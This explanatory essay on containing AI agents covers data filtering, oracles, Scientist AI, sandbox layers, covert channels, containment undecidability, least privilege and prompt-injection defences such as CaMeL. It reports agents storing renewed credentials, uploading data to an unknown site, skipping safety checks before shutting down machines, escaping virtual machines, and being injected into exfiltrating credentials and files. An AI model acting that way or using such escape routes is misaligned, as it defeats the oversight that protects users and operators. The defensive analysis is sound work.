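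O'Brien and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the mixed results of filtering. It worked well for biology, but two other groups found that filtering out toxic and harmful text sometimes made models easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien's group suspects that precise scientific knowledge depends on a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or going along with a harmful request needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text. If they are right, filtering won't remove an agent's habit of working around obstacles either.

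Most facts are easier to work out by reasoning than a password is. A commenter on O'Brien's post argued that a model with general knowledge of physics and chemistry could work out a deleted recipe from first principles, and that preventing this would mean crippling the reasoning that makes the model useful elsewhere. O'Brien also expects aggressive filtering to work only for a time. Rathi and Radford found that filtering got more effective as models grew, but they measured how much a model had absorbed from its training, while the commenter was worried about what it could figure out afterwards. Both could be right, in which case larger filtered models will know less about the subject but be better at reconstructing it.

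Filtering might still help if developers combine it with a sandbox. O'Brien has suggested removing knowledge of hacking while keeping other programming skill, because many of the measures that confine agents depend on computer security. An agent that knew little about breaking out would be easier to confine, even if the filtering only slowed its escape enough for somebody to notice. The Kimi result doesn't rule this out, but it suggests that filtering late in training won't be enough.

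### Systems that answer and don't act

If general skill has to stay, developers could instead remove the system's ability to act. A system that only answers questions can't delete a table of payments, however good its answers about databases are.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed the purest form of this, an AI they called an oracle, which affects the world only through its answers. They thought an oracle would probably be safer than an AI free to act, but not automatically safe, because answers also change things. Suppose developers reward an oracle for predictions that come true, and someone asks it whether a bank will fail. If people believe the oracle, answering "yes" may cause a run on the bank that makes the prediction come true.

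Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way around this in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). A random device hides a small share of the oracle's answers, say one in a hundred, before anyone reads them. The oracle's score depends only on how well these hidden answers match what actually happens. Because it can't tell which answers will count, its best policy is always to give the answer that would be right if nobody saw it, and it gains nothing by steering its readers.

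This "counterfactual oracle" is best suited to questions whose answers eventually become clear without anyone's judgement, such as next month's sales. It can't easily handle a request to design a better payment system, because the design would have to be scored without anyone reading it. The scheme also removes only the incentive to manipulate, so an accurate answer to a thief's question is still dangerous.

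Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the more practical proposal of building AI as a tool rather than an agent in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). A tool, in his sense, calculates which action would best serve some purpose and displays the result, with its likely effects and the alternatives. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which finds routes far better than a person can but doesn't drive the car. Since tools and agents differ only in the last step, Karnofsky thought people might get most of the intelligence without the risk.

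The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that year that a route is an unusually easy plan to check. If a plan had thousands of consequences, the program would have to pick out the ones its user would care about, and a person who approved its summary might miss the one that mattered. The four-line change to the charging code is hard to approve for the same reason.

Having the engineer run the coding agent's commands would also be slow. If running each command and copying back the result took a minute, a repair with 200 commands would take more than three hours of the engineer's day. The company could still use the model's knowledge, but it would lose most of the labour savings it hoped for.

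Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that AI could become capable of nearly everything without anybody building a single general agent. People would instead have a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, a limited budget and a point at which it stops. Some services would build new ones. Drexler called the collection Comprehensive AI Services. At the payment company, one service might locate faults, another write repairs and a third test them, with an engineer deciding what to pass along. No service would need the live database's password or have a goal that lasted beyond its own job.

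Drexler's services are allowed to act, so they give up less than an oracle does. Stripe's coding agents, which each do a single task on a disposable machine, look a bit like them. But the underlying technology has moved away from specialised systems. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro jointly on hundreds of kinds of task, and companies commonly use one general model behind many products. That bothers some of their customers. Sarah Edwards, a British MP, asked the AI Security Institute in October 2026 why anyone needed to train public-sector models "on everything in the world", according to a remark quoted under O'Brien's post. The answer is that breadth helps with narrow jobs too. Repairing a payment service, for example, takes English, several programming languages and some idea of how banks work.

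The remaining danger comes from how systems are connected. A fault-finder, a repairer and a tester that pass work to one another automatically can behave very much like an agent. Drexler claimed that people wouldn't need to build agents to get general capability. He didn't deny that they could, and his claim leaves open whether they would want to.

### Why people build agents anyway

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI systems built only to advise people would become agents, for two reasons. The first is commercial, because a system that waits for a person to approve every step is slower and more expensive than one that acts on its own, so companies that use agents will tend to beat those that don't. In stock trading, for example, the opportunity is gone by the time a human trader has read the recommendation.

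The other reason is that acting makes a system smarter. Learning involves choices, such as which examples to study, which experiment to run, how long to think and when to look something up. A system that makes these choices itself and learns from the results should become better, even at answering questions, than one that passively receives its data. A coding model that can run its own tests, for example, can learn from the ones its code fails. If Gwern is right, a developer can't build the best possible tool and leave out agency, because the tool needs some agency to become that good.

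Later developments support both arguments. AI companies now sell agents as a main product, and Moonshot credits K3.1 Pro's gains to much more practice through reinforcement learning. But Gwern's argument is about cost and competition, and it doesn't show that a system that only answers questions would be useless. In some work, such as medical advice or legal research, people may want to make the decisions themselves. A company that accepts the slower system in those fields avoids the accidents that come from unattended action.

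A more basic objection is that a short program can turn almost any good answering system into an agent. The program prompts the system for the command that would best advance a given goal, runs that command, and prompts again with the result, much as a coding agent's harness does. In March 2023, within weeks of OpenAI's release of GPT-4, the programmer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, which put the model in such a loop.

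Auto-GPT didn't work very well, often repeating itself or losing track of the goal. This partly supports defenders of tool AI, who can reply that a model that has never practised long tasks won't become a strong agent just because somebody adds a loop. That reply gets weaker as models improve, because a system that can give an expert good advice at every step of a long job has most of what it needs to do the job itself. Leaving out the loop therefore helps a company that controls its own system keep it as a tool, but does little to stop someone who has downloaded the weights or can send the system unlimited questions.

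### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues took up the idea again in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose a system called Scientist AI, meant to model the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true.

Scientist AI's training data would still include an enormous amount of human writing. A language model trained on human writing learns to produce text like it, and can pick up people's aims and deceptions along with their knowledge. If an engineer wrote "this repair is safe", Scientist AI would instead record only that an engineer wrote it. Its theories would then have to explain why. Perhaps the repair is safe, or perhaps the engineer was wrong or wrote it to get home sooner.

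To judge an action $a$, the system would average over its theories $T$, giving more weight to those that the data $D$ support:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, T)$$

A theory gets a high weight $P(T \mid D)$ if it is simple and explains the data well. Suppose the coding agent proposes to install its four-line change. Under the leading theory, with a weight of 90%, slow replies from the card network cause the double charges and the change has a 0.1% chance of doing harm. Under a rival theory, with a weight of 10%, the fault lies elsewhere and the chance of harm is 30%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3.1%. A company that blocks anything above 1% would therefore stop the change, but would have let it through if the system had used only the leading theory's estimate of 0.1%.

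A more cautious rule would use the worst estimate from any reasonably plausible theory, which here is 30%. Bengio, Cohen and others studied rules of this kind in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Such rules give stronger protection, but they also block more good repairs, because one can nearly always think of some theory under which a change goes wrong.

Such a system might be expected to have no goals because the data and the theories determine the right probability, regardless of how anyone uses the answer. Its training would reward only the accuracy of that probability, not anything that happens afterwards. It would also keep no memory between questions that could support a long plan. This argument is plausible for the ideal system, but the real one would be a neural network that approximates the sum, because nobody can list every theory, and it could leave out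 the theory that predicted the disaster. Bengio and his co-authors expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, so that a more capable Scientist AI would also be safer. That would be very valuable, but it depends on the training working as intended.

Their design includes an answer to Gwern. Scientist AI could calculate how much each possible result of an experiment would change its beliefs, then recommend the experiment it expected to learn the most from. People or simple programs would run it. The system would get some of the benefit of choosing its own data, but only as fast as the laboratory could work. For commercial work, they suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail. Companies would keep their agents, and Scientist AI would estimate the danger of each proposed action and block the risky ones. A company would then lose only the actions wrongly blocked, plus the time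 and computing power needed to check every action.

They also accept that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent by running it in a loop, so its owner would have to guard it and limit how people used it. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. In July 2026 the Singapore Consensus still described Scientist AI as something that could one day check agents' actions, and called methods that put firm numerical limits on bad behaviour impractical for the most advanced systems. Nobody has yet shown that a Scientist AI can keep up with a strong agent on real work. A Scientist AI that could keep up would also be useful to a thief, who might ask it where the payment code was weak.

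## How does a sandbox limit harm, and what must it let through?

Even if a skilled model has to keep its general abilities, developers can restrict the machine on which it uses them. A sandbox encloses the environment where the harness runs the model's commands. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this setup for the institute's own tests. The harness stays outside the sandbox and passes in only the commands that the model requests, so the agent can use a whole computer without touching AISI's own systems.

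A perfectly sealed sandbox would be useless, though, because the engineer could never get the repaired code out of it.

### Six layers around a coding agent

Without a sandbox, the agent investigating the double charges runs with the engineer's access. It can open every file on the laptop, including the old configuration file with the password to the live database, and connect to any address on the internet. Engineers restrict this access in layers.

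Process isolation is the lightest kind of sandbox. The operating system limits a running program to a list of permitted folders and connections. If the agent's test script tries to open an old configuration file outside those folders, it gets an error. The harness could instead check each command before running it, but NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why that is weaker. Once a command starts a second program, the harness can't control that program, but the operating system's rules still apply to it. These rules restrict only the programs they cover. The command sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaves out the agent's built-in tools and some add-ons, so Anthropic advises users who want one boundary around everything to run the whole product inside a sandbox.

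A container also gives the agent its own files and its own list of running programs. If the agent tries to unblock a stuck test by shutting down every database program it can find, it stops only the test database in the container and leaves the engineer's other databases running. But a container shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to open a file or send data, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program in the container take over the whole machine.

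A virtual machine removes that shared part by imitating a complete computer with its own kernel, so an agent that took over that kernel would control only the imitation. NVIDIA recommends virtual machines for this reason, and finds that the delay they add is often small compared with the model's response time. But Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security firm Trail of Bits, which concluded from a test that ordinary virtual machines have too many features that might hide a flaw to contain a modern agent skilled at hacking. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that a virtual machine with fewer features gave some containment but still had vulnerabilities.

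Process isolation, containers and virtual machines determine how hard it is for the agent to escape the sandbox. The agent's files, connections and credentials determine what it can reach without escaping, and they probably matter more in ordinary use, when the agent isn't attacking anything.

File mounts are the folders that the engineer shares with the sandbox. The agent might get the payment service's code, which it can change, and a set of made-up payment histories, which it can only read. Programs inside the sandbox then have no access to the old configuration file. Anthropic also offers a setting that lets an agent change files but not delete them. NVIDIA says the agent shouldn't be able to edit its own settings files, even in a shared folder it can otherwise change, because the harness may later run instructions from those files outside the sandbox.

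Strict egress control blocks every outgoing connection that isn't on an approved list. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describes how Microsoft came to adopt it for an agent that looks after cloud services. The agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it found a free text-recognition website and uploaded the picture. The picture was only a test image, but with a real one the agent could have given customer data to an unknown company while doing its job.

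Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that a sandbox's limits on files and network connections depend on each other. An agent with open connections can send out any secret it manages to read, and one that can change any file could alter system files, escape the sandbox and regain network access.

The last layer keeps credentials outside the sandbox. The coding agent needs a login to save its repair in the company's code repository. Microsoft gives the agent a placeholder, and a separate program outside the sandbox replaces it with the real credential as the request leaves. Each placeholder works once, for one operation at one destination, so a thief couldn't use an old one found in a log. In an early test, before this change, the agent's temporary login had expired. The agent worked out from the harness's code how to request another, asked a researcher to complete the login,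 and stored the new credentials for later.

Placeholders don't help when a password appears in the material the agent reads, as it did in the old configuration file. Microsoft is still piloting a filter for such cases.

### Three products with different boundaries

Anthropic compared the sandboxes around three of its own products in May 2026.

| Product | Where commands run | What the agent can do | What it can damage |
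|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Run code, produce files, use connected services | That session's files and any connected services |
| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox on the user's machine | Read files, change the project folder, use the network with permission | The project folder and whatever the user approves |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's machine | Work on folders the user has shared | Those folders and any connected services |

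The claude.ai container is the safest for the user but the least useful for fixing the payment service, because it has no access to the engineer's files and keeps nothing after the session. The engineer would have to guess which code contained the fault, upload it, and copy the fix back by hand. If the container failed, Anthropic and its other customers would be harmed first, so most of the preparation for launch was ordinary server security.

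Claude Code can do the whole repair where the code already is, but in exchange, the user can let commands run outside the sandbox. A program outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a user who is tired or persuaded by a request may approve running one without it. Anthropic accepts this partly because most users are developers, who can read a command and judge what it would do. Inside the sandbox, the agent mostly works without asking, which cut permission requests by 84%.

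Cowork is for office work, and Anthropic doesn't expect its users to judge commands. The first version ran the entire agent inside a virtual machine, and nothing outside had the authority to make exceptions. When the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't explain what had gone wrong, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and kept running code inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal. Customers also pointed out that the security software on a company's computers can't monitor what happens inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but they can't watch the agent live as they would other programs.

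Moving from claude.ai to Claude Code seems to make Claude more useful while increasing the harm it could do. Cowork fits this pattern less neatly because its agent works on the user's real files in a stronger sandbox than Claude Code's. The drawbacks are mostly slower starts, awkward monitoring and fewer exceptions to the sandbox's restrictions. These are real engineering problems, but they don't grow in proportion to the harm prevented.

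### One boundary for careless users, attackers and models

A harmful command can come from a careless user, an attacker or the model itself. If the database password never enters the sandbox, the agent can't reveal it in any of these cases, so the engineer doesn't need to predict where the command will come from.

Training and filters only make a bad command less likely. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that a guard which correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and attackers can search for those failures. According to Anthropic's figures, prompt injection against its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt.

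In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked like routine work but included a step to read the employee's stored cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

The researcher repeated a single prompt 25 times, so the figure shows that this prompt worked reliably, not how often such tricks work in general. The prompt worked because Anthropic's filters look for actions that the user didn't ask for, and here the user had asked. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach or blocked the connection would have stopped the theft without anyone having to recognise it.

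Blocking connections is harder when the agent needs some of them. Cowork can't work without contacting Anthropic's own servers, so its approved list included them. Outside researchers showed that hidden instructions in a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to Anthropic's servers, into an account that the attacker controlled. The egress control allowed the upload, as designed, because the destination was on the approved list.

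Anthropic used to think of the list as a set of safe destinations, but now thinks of each entry as permission to use every function the agent can reach there. For the payment service, approving the website that hosts the company's code could also allow uploads to a stranger's project there. Anthropic fixed the problem for its own servers by letting requests through only if they carry the credential issued to that virtual machine. Microsoft similarly ties each placeholder to a particular repository rather than the whole site.

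This makes the list safer but harder to write, because somebody has to know what each service can do, including functions its owner adds later. The failure also came from the newest part of the sandbox. Anthropic found that standard virtual machines and containers had held up across its products, while the software it wrote to control outgoing traffic had not. That finding predates the Trail of Bits test, and an agent that sets out to attack its virtual machine is harder to contain.

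### Shared machines carry information

Information can still get out of a sandbox even if the engineer removes every approved destination. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be certain that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Files and messages are the obvious routes, but the program must also send its owner a bill, and it could hide a few bits of the customer's data in the amount. It could also alternate between heavy and light use of the machine, and a second program could read the pattern as ones and zeros by measuring how fast its own work ran.

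Lampson called routes like the last one covert channels, because they weren't designed for communication. He showed that a program would leak nothing if it kept no memory between uses and never called another program, but he considered this "quite impractical". Even reading from a disk or sharing a processor involves the operating system, which other programs also use. As a more practical alternative, he suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

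Limiting how fast data can leave a sandbox protects large secrets much better than short ones. At one bit per second, a covert channel would take about 250 years to leak a gigabyte of payment records (8 billion bits), but just over two minutes to leak a 128-bit encryption key. Companies that limit the rate therefore still have to keep short secrets out of the sandbox.

Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise an early reply to Lampson, which held that designers could close the ordinary channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones would slow the system unreasonably and might be impossible wherever programs share physical equipment. That still seems right, though the practical danger is easy to overstate, because a covert channel needs a receiver. An agent that has misunderstood its task has no other program waiting to pick up its signals, so these channels matter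 mainly when an attacker already has a program nearby or when several agents share a machine.

Information also gets into a sandbox. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an agent whose only outside network connection was a link to the language models it needed. The researchers told the agent to find out where it was and why. It identified the institute and a member of staff by name, and found a list of more than a thousand model names, from which it reconstructed a history of the institute's research. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to get the same facts.

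The agent was instructed to look, so the experiment can't show that agents would do so unprompted. It does show how many traces of the outside world a working sandbox contains. Removing them all might not hide the test, because an unnaturally empty computer is also a sign of one.

### A useful answer is also a way out

Engineers could in principle close every covert channel by giving the agent its own computer in a locked room with no network connection. Someone would still have to read the results and act on them, which is why, in *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom didn't consider even an oracle automatically safe. A system that lets nothing out benefits nobody, and the philosopher David Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless" (quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, 2020).

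The answer might directly manipulate the person reading it. In 2002 Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations and persuaded the people guarding it to let it out. He didn't publish the conversations, so we can learn little from them except that a person managed it. One proposed defence is to allow only yes-or-no answers. That would leave little room for persuasion, but the engineer would have to ask very many questions to get a repair.

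For a coding agent, the more likely danger is in the code it writes. Once the engineer installs the four-line change to the charging code, it runs on the live service, outside the sandbox. If the change is wrong, it harms customers, however well the sandbox contained the agent while it was writing.

Limiting the size of the output slows a leak, but it doesn't stop a harmful repair, because a good repair of 200 characters and a disastrous one may differ in a single character. Checking the contents of the repair before anyone uses it is what protects the customers. A sandbox can't do that check, but it makes time for it by keeping the change away from the live service until somebody has approved it.

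### What the undecidability theorem rules out

Rice's theorem suggests that no program could do this checking perfectly in every case. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no procedure can correctly decide in finite time, for every program and input, whether running that program on that input will harm people.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no procedure can do this for every program. If a perfect predictor existed, someone could write a program that applied the predictor to its own code. The program would then run forever if it was predicted to stop, and stop if it was predicted to run forever, so the prediction would be wrong in either case.

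Now suppose that someone had a perfect harm checker, called Harm. Take any program $T$ and input $I$, and build a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then does something harmful. It reaches the harmful step only if $T$ stops. So

$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{yes} \iff T \text{ stops on } I$$

The harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem. Since nothing can solve the halting problem, there is no perfect harm checker.

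To get from there to "superintelligence cannot be contained", Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and has at least one harmful action available. They also define containment strictly, as stopping the machine whenever it would do harm and letting it run whenever it wouldn't. Switching the machine off meets only the first requirement. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect version of full separation, in which a checker removes all the harm from any program and none of the usefulness. It doesn't rule out partial separation, such as a checker that blocks whatever it can't verify.

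*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts the mathematics but objects that engineers only have to judge the program in front of them, not every possible program. In the same way, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Developers could also design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, similarly argue that alignment remains provable for systems built so that they always stop. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, goes further and disputes whether such impossibility proofs apply in general to traits such as being contained.

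Engineers can prove things about a sandbox without predicting what the agent inside it will do. If a machine has no network connection, then no program on it can use the network, including HaltHarm. If the sandbox shuts everything down after an hour, nobody needs to solve the halting problem to know that the agent will stop. This is a better answer for a coding agent than the suggestion that an AI shouldn't run arbitrary programs, which is of limited use when the agent's work is writing and running new programs all day. CSER mentions that researchers have already proved an operating system correct, so proofs about sandboxes are more than a theoretical hope, though they cover only the parts and assumptions that someone has written down.

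Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that a fixed system may be verifiable at one moment, but that no general procedure can determine whether it will still be safe after it modifies itself. Sandboxing also addresses part of this objection, because an agent that rewrites itself inside a sandbox doesn't thereby rewrite the sandbox. Gumbau Mezquita would rightly reply that a sandboxed system gives something up in exchange for the guarantee. The coding agent can't use real payment histories or most of the internet because of the file and network limits.

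None of this makes a capable agent easy to predict, as CSER also says. Alfonseca and colleagues expect the best possible checker to have a small error rate in practice. In the 2016 draft of their paper, they observed that people use phones every day without proof that the software is safe, though they doubted whether the same confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. For the payment company, a flaw in the sandbox or a poor code review is a much more pressing worry than the halting problem.

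### Which work fits inside

A sealed sandbox suits work that someone can check before using it. The double-charging repair fits well if the engineer can reproduce the fault with made-up customers. The engineer copies the code into the sandbox, where the agent can change anything, and takes out only a small change and its test results. Analysing a copy of last year's sales also fits, as long as the copy contains nothing secret or the sandbox has no outside connections. The time spent checking limits the benefit. The sandbox still protects the company, but the agent saves no time if an engineer needs a day to be sure of a change that would have taken a day to write.

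Some tasks that seem to require outside action can be split between an agent inside the sandbox and a simple program outside it. Suppose a company owes refunds to 400 customers who paid twice. The agent could prepare the list from a copy of the records, and the outside program could confirm that each customer has two matching charges before sending any money. The company gets nearly all the benefit without giving the agent access to a bank account. This works because refunds can wait a few hours and a short rule is enough to check them.

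Other work is useful only if the agent acts on the real system while the problem is happening, as when it answers worried customers or keeps a payment service running overnight. Microsoft's cloud agent does this kind of work. It was instructed to shut down certain virtual machines only after five safety checks. Once, a logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead with the shutdown because its records showed that shutting down had been safe in an earlier case. Shutting down machines was part of its job, so it had to have access to them, and it didn't need to escape from anything or steal a credential.

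## How much usefulness is lost when tools and permissions are restricted?

Microsoft's cloud agent needed its dangerous access, but most agents also hold access unrelated to their jobs, and removing it should reduce their usefulness very little. The agent repairing the payment service, for example, never needed the password to the live database. But nobody knows exactly what an agent will need until it starts work, so engineers who cut its permissions in advance will sometimes cut the wrong ones. By 2026 several groups had measured how much useful work is lost this way.

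### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The rule of least privilege goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which states that a program should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". For example, a program that prints invoices should be able to read addresses but not move money. If it has a bug or an attacker takes it over, the worst it can do is leak addresses and print bad invoices.

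A program can also do harm with permissions it needs. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded customers' usage in a billing file. Customers could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them chose the billing file. The customer wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing data.

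University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe the compiler's two sources of authority, its own and the customer's. Least privilege wouldn't have prevented the accident, because the compiler needed both. It needed a way to use only the customer's authority when it opened a file the customer had named.

Agents are very easy to trick into misusing their authority, because they hold their owner's credentials and take instructions in ordinary language from almost anything they read. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) calls them confused deputies "by construction". If a customer's complaint tells the agent to refund every charge on another account and the agent complies, the payment system receives only a valid request from an agent that is allowed to make refunds. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that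 a valid credential may get an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions anyone has authorised.

Least privilege is also harder to apply to agents because the permissions they need can change with each request. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list its permissions before anyone installs it. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with an agent working on GitLab, a website where programmers keep code and discuss faults. When the user types "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", the agent needs to open one page and write in one box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. The safe way to work them out is to wipe the agent's memory of the conversation, but then it forgets what it was doing. If it keeps its memory, text from the page may already be influencing which permissions it asks for.

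The double charges are a harder case, because the engineer doesn't know where the fault is. The agent might need the code, the server logs, the card network's documentation or all three. Granting everything abandons least privilege, but if the engineer grants only the code, they will have to come back and add access when the agent needs the logs.

Asking the model to predict what access it will need doesn't work well either. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites a benchmark, AuthBench, on which leading models left out access that the task required and granted access that it didn't. Agents also don't always choose the least powerful tool that would do the job. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026), an agent was given a command line as well as simple tools for reading and writing files. In 4 of 10 runs,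 it used the command line for work that the file tools could have done.

Engineers can instead grant permissions late. Iyer and Babu hide each risky tool until the task needs it and a trusted check has authorised its use. While an agent is summarising an email, the tool for sending email stays hidden. If the user wants a reply, the tool appears after the system has confirmed the recipient. In their tests, agents still completed the tasks that needed authorisation, and planted instructions never triggered a hidden tool. The protection failed when an attacker could forge the confirmation, for instance by writing it into an email that the system trusted.

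This approach probably suits an email agent much better than a coding agent, because somebody has to write down in advance what each tool does and when it is safe. That is manageable for "send email" but hopeless for a command line, which can do nearly anything. Goel describes a coding agent that can't do its job without a command line. Its owner can still remove the credentials and network connections that the command line would otherwise inherit from its environment.

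### Rules about combinations

An agent that can both read secrets and send email could leak those secrets, but either ability alone is fairly harmless. This suggests restricting combinations of tools rather than individual tools.

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, proposed the best-known rule of this kind. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against building an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. An attacker could plant an instruction in that text telling such an agent to fetch the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

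An agent can easily end up with all three by accident. Willison notes that an agent can leak data by loading an image from a web address or by showing its user a link to click. A single tool may also supply all three. One connector for GitHub, another site where programmers keep code, let an agent read public messages that anyone could post, open private projects and publish changes.

Willison's rule is only about theft, and an agent can do plenty of damage without sending data anywhere. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of it. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

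- it processes input that its owner can't trust;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three must have human supervision or some other reliable check. The limit applies to the whole session because a planted instruction stays in the model's context until the session ends. The rule would apply to some jobs at the payment company as follows.

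| Job | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Changes or sends things | Can run alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the service, reading only what staff wrote | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Look up the card network's error codes on the open web | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Search real payment records and report to the engineer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Read a complaint, check the payments and send a refund | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
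| Repair the live service overnight with help from the open web | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The payment records count as untrusted because customers can type whatever they like into the reference field of a payment.

The two jobs that need a person are among the most valuable to automate, since refunds are numerous and faults at night are urgent. Splitting a job into sessions recovers some of that value. Meta allows an agent to start on the open web, then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens internal systems. The overnight agent could then read the live logs and diagnose the fault, but it would have to leave the repair for someone to approve in the morning.

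Even the jobs that can run alone require human work that is easy to overlook. Meta's example of an internal coding agent is very close to the first row. To keep out untrusted text, Meta suggests filtering everything the agent reads by who wrote it and having people review whatever the filter blocks by mistake. That could be a lot of reviewing, because most software relies on free components that strangers wrote.

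In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's rule, but he soon added the correction that an agent may do harm even without access to anything private if it reads untrusted text and can change things. At the payment company, a web page could cause the agent to add a hidden weakness to the code it was writing. Meta also says its rule doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes. In the first row, the agent could install a bad four-line change on the live service even with no attacker involved.

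### CaMeL: fixing the plan first

The refund job fails the Rule of Two because the agent reads a stranger's complaint and then decides what to do. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, would have the agent decide what to do before reading the complaint. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced the system, and *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how it works.

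CaMeL uses two models. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. Suppose a member of staff asks the agent to refund complaint 812 if the company charged the customer twice. The privileged model might write something like this:

```
complaint = read_complaint(812)
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", complaint)
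charges = look_up_charges(account)
if same_charge_twice(charges):
    refund_duplicate(charges)
```

At this point neither model has read the complaint. When the program runs, the quarantined model reads the complaint and returns an account number. A request in the complaint for a copy of the customer database has no effect, because the program has no step that copies the database and the model that wrote the program never reads the request.

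Willison had proposed this part of the design in 2023, and Debenedetti's group found a flaw in it. Although the complaint can't add steps to the program, it can corrupt the values the program uses. A hidden instruction in the complaint could make the quarantined model return someone else's account number, and the program would then send the refund to that account.

CaMeL deals with this by running the program in its own interpreter, which tags every value with where it came from and who may see it. Here the account number came from the complaint, and the list of charges came from the account number, so both are tagged as untrusted. (CaMeL calls the tags capabilities, a computer security term unrelated to a model's skill.) Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The company's policy might accept an account number from a complaint only if the account belongs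 to the person who sent the complaint. If it doesn't, the interpreter blocks the refund or refers it to a member of staff.

So the refund job could run without a person most of the time, which the Rule of Two permits when some other check is reliable. But the company has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Debenedetti's group acknowledge that this is a burden, and that users asked to approve too many exceptions will stop reading them. CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026), which re-tested it, attributes the delay to writing the program, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

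A larger loss comes from work that the agent can't plan before reading anything. To find the cause of the double charges, the agent has to read a log, open whichever file the log points to, and decide from that file where to look next. A program that the agent wrote before seeing the log could hardly contain those steps.

AgentDojo is the usual test for such defences. According to *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025), it has 97 realistic tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work, each paired with prompt injections meant to divert the agent. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the attacks with comparable performance.

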